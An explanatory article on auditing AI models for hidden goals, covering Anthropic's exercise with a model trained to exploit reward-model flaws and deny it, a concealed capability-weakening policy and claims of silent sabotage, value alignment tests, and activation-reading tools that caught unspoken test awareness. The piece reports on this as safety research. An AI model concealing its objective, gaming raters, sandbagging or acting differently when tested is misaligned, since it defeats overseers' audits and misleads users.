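Anthropic deliberately built a model that conceals an objective, to test whether investigators could uncover it. The researchers, including Jermyn, call this kind of investigation an *alignment audit*. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe the exercise in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

The planted objective was to please *reward models*, the automated raters that developers use in training, by exploiting their flaws. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 such flaws. One supposed flaw was that raters prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong in the dish. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting some of the flaws. It went on to exploit others that it had only read about, which is evidence that it had learned a general aim and not just a set of habits.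 Finally, they trained it not to admit the objective when asked.

Four teams who didn't know the model's objective had up to three days to find it. Three teams had the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and its training data, and all three succeeded. They searched the data, tested the model's behaviour and examined its internal features. The fourth team could only chat with the model, and failed. Someone using an ordinary assistant has roughly the same access as the fourth team.

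Only one team was in that position, so the exercise can't show how much of the difference came from access and how much from skill or luck. The invented documents also made the training data unusually revealing, since training data would seldom describe a real objective that emerged by accident. Conversation was still of some use. In later work, researchers who already knew the objective had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and there it revealed things it had learned to deny when answering as the assistant.

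A hidden aim can also come from the developer. Breunig quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, which said that some safeguards against its use in AI development would make it less effective and would not be visible to the user. A Fable 5 user working on machine learning could have agreed on a goal with the model and still received deliberately weaker help. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism. It later limited Fable 5.2's abilities in some areas of AI research, but announced this at launch. In November 2026, some users still claimed that Claude was silently sabotaging their projects. Breunig's title suggests that changes made by an over-eager assistant can look like sabotage. A user who sees only the damaged project may be unable to tell the difference between the two.

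### Testing choices instead of words

One alternative to asking an agent for its goal is to give it decisions that only an agent with the right goal would get right. In *Value Alignment Verification* (2021), Brown, Schneider and colleagues compare this to a driving test, which has to be short but should still tell good drivers from bad ones. They count an agent as aligned in a given environment if, from every starting situation s,

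V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε

V* is the best result the person could get, and V^π is the result of the agent's behaviour π, both measured by the person's values. ε is the shortfall of V^π below V* that the person will tolerate. An exactly aligned agent has no shortfall.

The person can't try every situation, so the method looks for a few choices whose answers determine the rest. It assumes the agent scores each outcome as a weighted sum of features, w′ · φ, and picks the outcome with the highest score. If the agent prefers outcome A to outcome B, then w′ · (φ(A) − φ(B)) > 0, so each answer rules out some possible weights. The answers to some questions already imply the answers to many others, so the test can leave those others out.

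Suppose the agent must either delete a whole batch of accounts or leave it alone. It values each idle account removed at *a* and loses *b* for each account in use that it removes, while leaving the batch scores 0. The administrator never wants to lose an account in use just to clear up to 100 idle ones. Two questions are enough to check this:

- Would the agent delete one idle account? If so, *a* is above 0.
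- Would it delete 100 idle accounts together with one in use? If not, 100*a* is less than *b*.

An agent that passes will delete any batch that contains only idle accounts and leave any batch that mixes up to 100 idle accounts with at least one in use. Asking about 50 idle accounts and one in use is unnecessary, because if the benefit of deleting 100 idle accounts is less than the harm of deleting one in use, so is the benefit of deleting 50.

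The guarantee holds only if the agent uses the same weights in the test and at work, and considers the features that the person cares about. An agent that recognises use only by logins would count the payment scripts' accounts as idle. It could pass both questions and still delete those accounts, unless the test included one like them. An agent with a hidden objective might also choose differently if it could tell it was being tested.

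Brown and colleagues prove their exact results for agents that reveal their values or their preferences between outcomes. When the tester can only watch the agent's actions, they rely on rules of thumb that may pass a misaligned agent. They tried the tests in simple grid worlds and simulated driving. A language model has no known list of weights that describes its values, and a small change of wording can alter what it chooses, so a handful of decisions can't certify that it is aligned, though they can still expose a bad rule. Before the real deletion, the administrator could give the agent a made-up database with a few awkward accounts and see which ones it removes.

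### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers can also look for a model's inclinations in its *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) presents an interface that shows ordinary users some of these inclinations while they write instructions for a chatbot. It covers 16 traits in opposing pairs, including empathy, formality and sycophancy.

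To measure empathy, for example, they had a small Llama model respond to 40 situations, such as a friend losing a job, under five instructions to be understanding and five to be detached. They discarded responses that didn't show the intended behaviour, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to empathy. When a user writes new instructions, the interface measures how far the activations at the end of the instructions point in that direction. It shows the scores for all the traits on a circular chart before the conversation starts.

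In an online study, participants designed a chatbot for emotional support, with or without the chart. Their expectations differed from the measured activations on 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. Someone who writes "be supportive" may therefore get a chatbot that flatters more than they expect. The chart didn't change how people revised their instructions, but it made them trust the chatbot more. This added trust isn't obviously an improvement, since people who see a worrying score should trust the chatbot less. The scores are also predictions from internal activity, so a mismatch with them doesn't prove that people would have misjudged the chatbot's behaviour in conversation.

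A newer technique translates activations into sentences, so that it isn't restricted to a list of traits chosen in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first turns a set of activations h into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training reduces the average of

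‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the rebuilt version. A description that leaves out what the activations contain makes the second copy's job harder, so the first copy learns to include it. After training, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case where it replied in Russian, the tool's descriptions suggested that it had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, though it hadn't said so. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. The tool also found signs that Opus 4.6 sometimes thought it was being tested without saying so, which is a problem for any check that relies on the model's decisions in tests.

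The descriptions can be wrong too, because training rewards them for helping to rebuild the activations, not directly for being true. They sometimes name a specific king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more reliable when it recurs across neighbouring words. The researchers also tested whether the descriptions correspond to something that affects behaviour. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

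Automated investigators with the tool were better at finding the cause of the misbehaviour in the model from Anthropic's hidden-objective exercise, and could find it without the model's training data. They still needed access to the model's activations, which a company using an assistant over the internet normally doesn't have.

In Anthropic's latest assessment of such methods, from December 2026, Lindsey said that fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, but translating its activity into text is proving practical. Anthropic now runs monitors on its products that build on these tools, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
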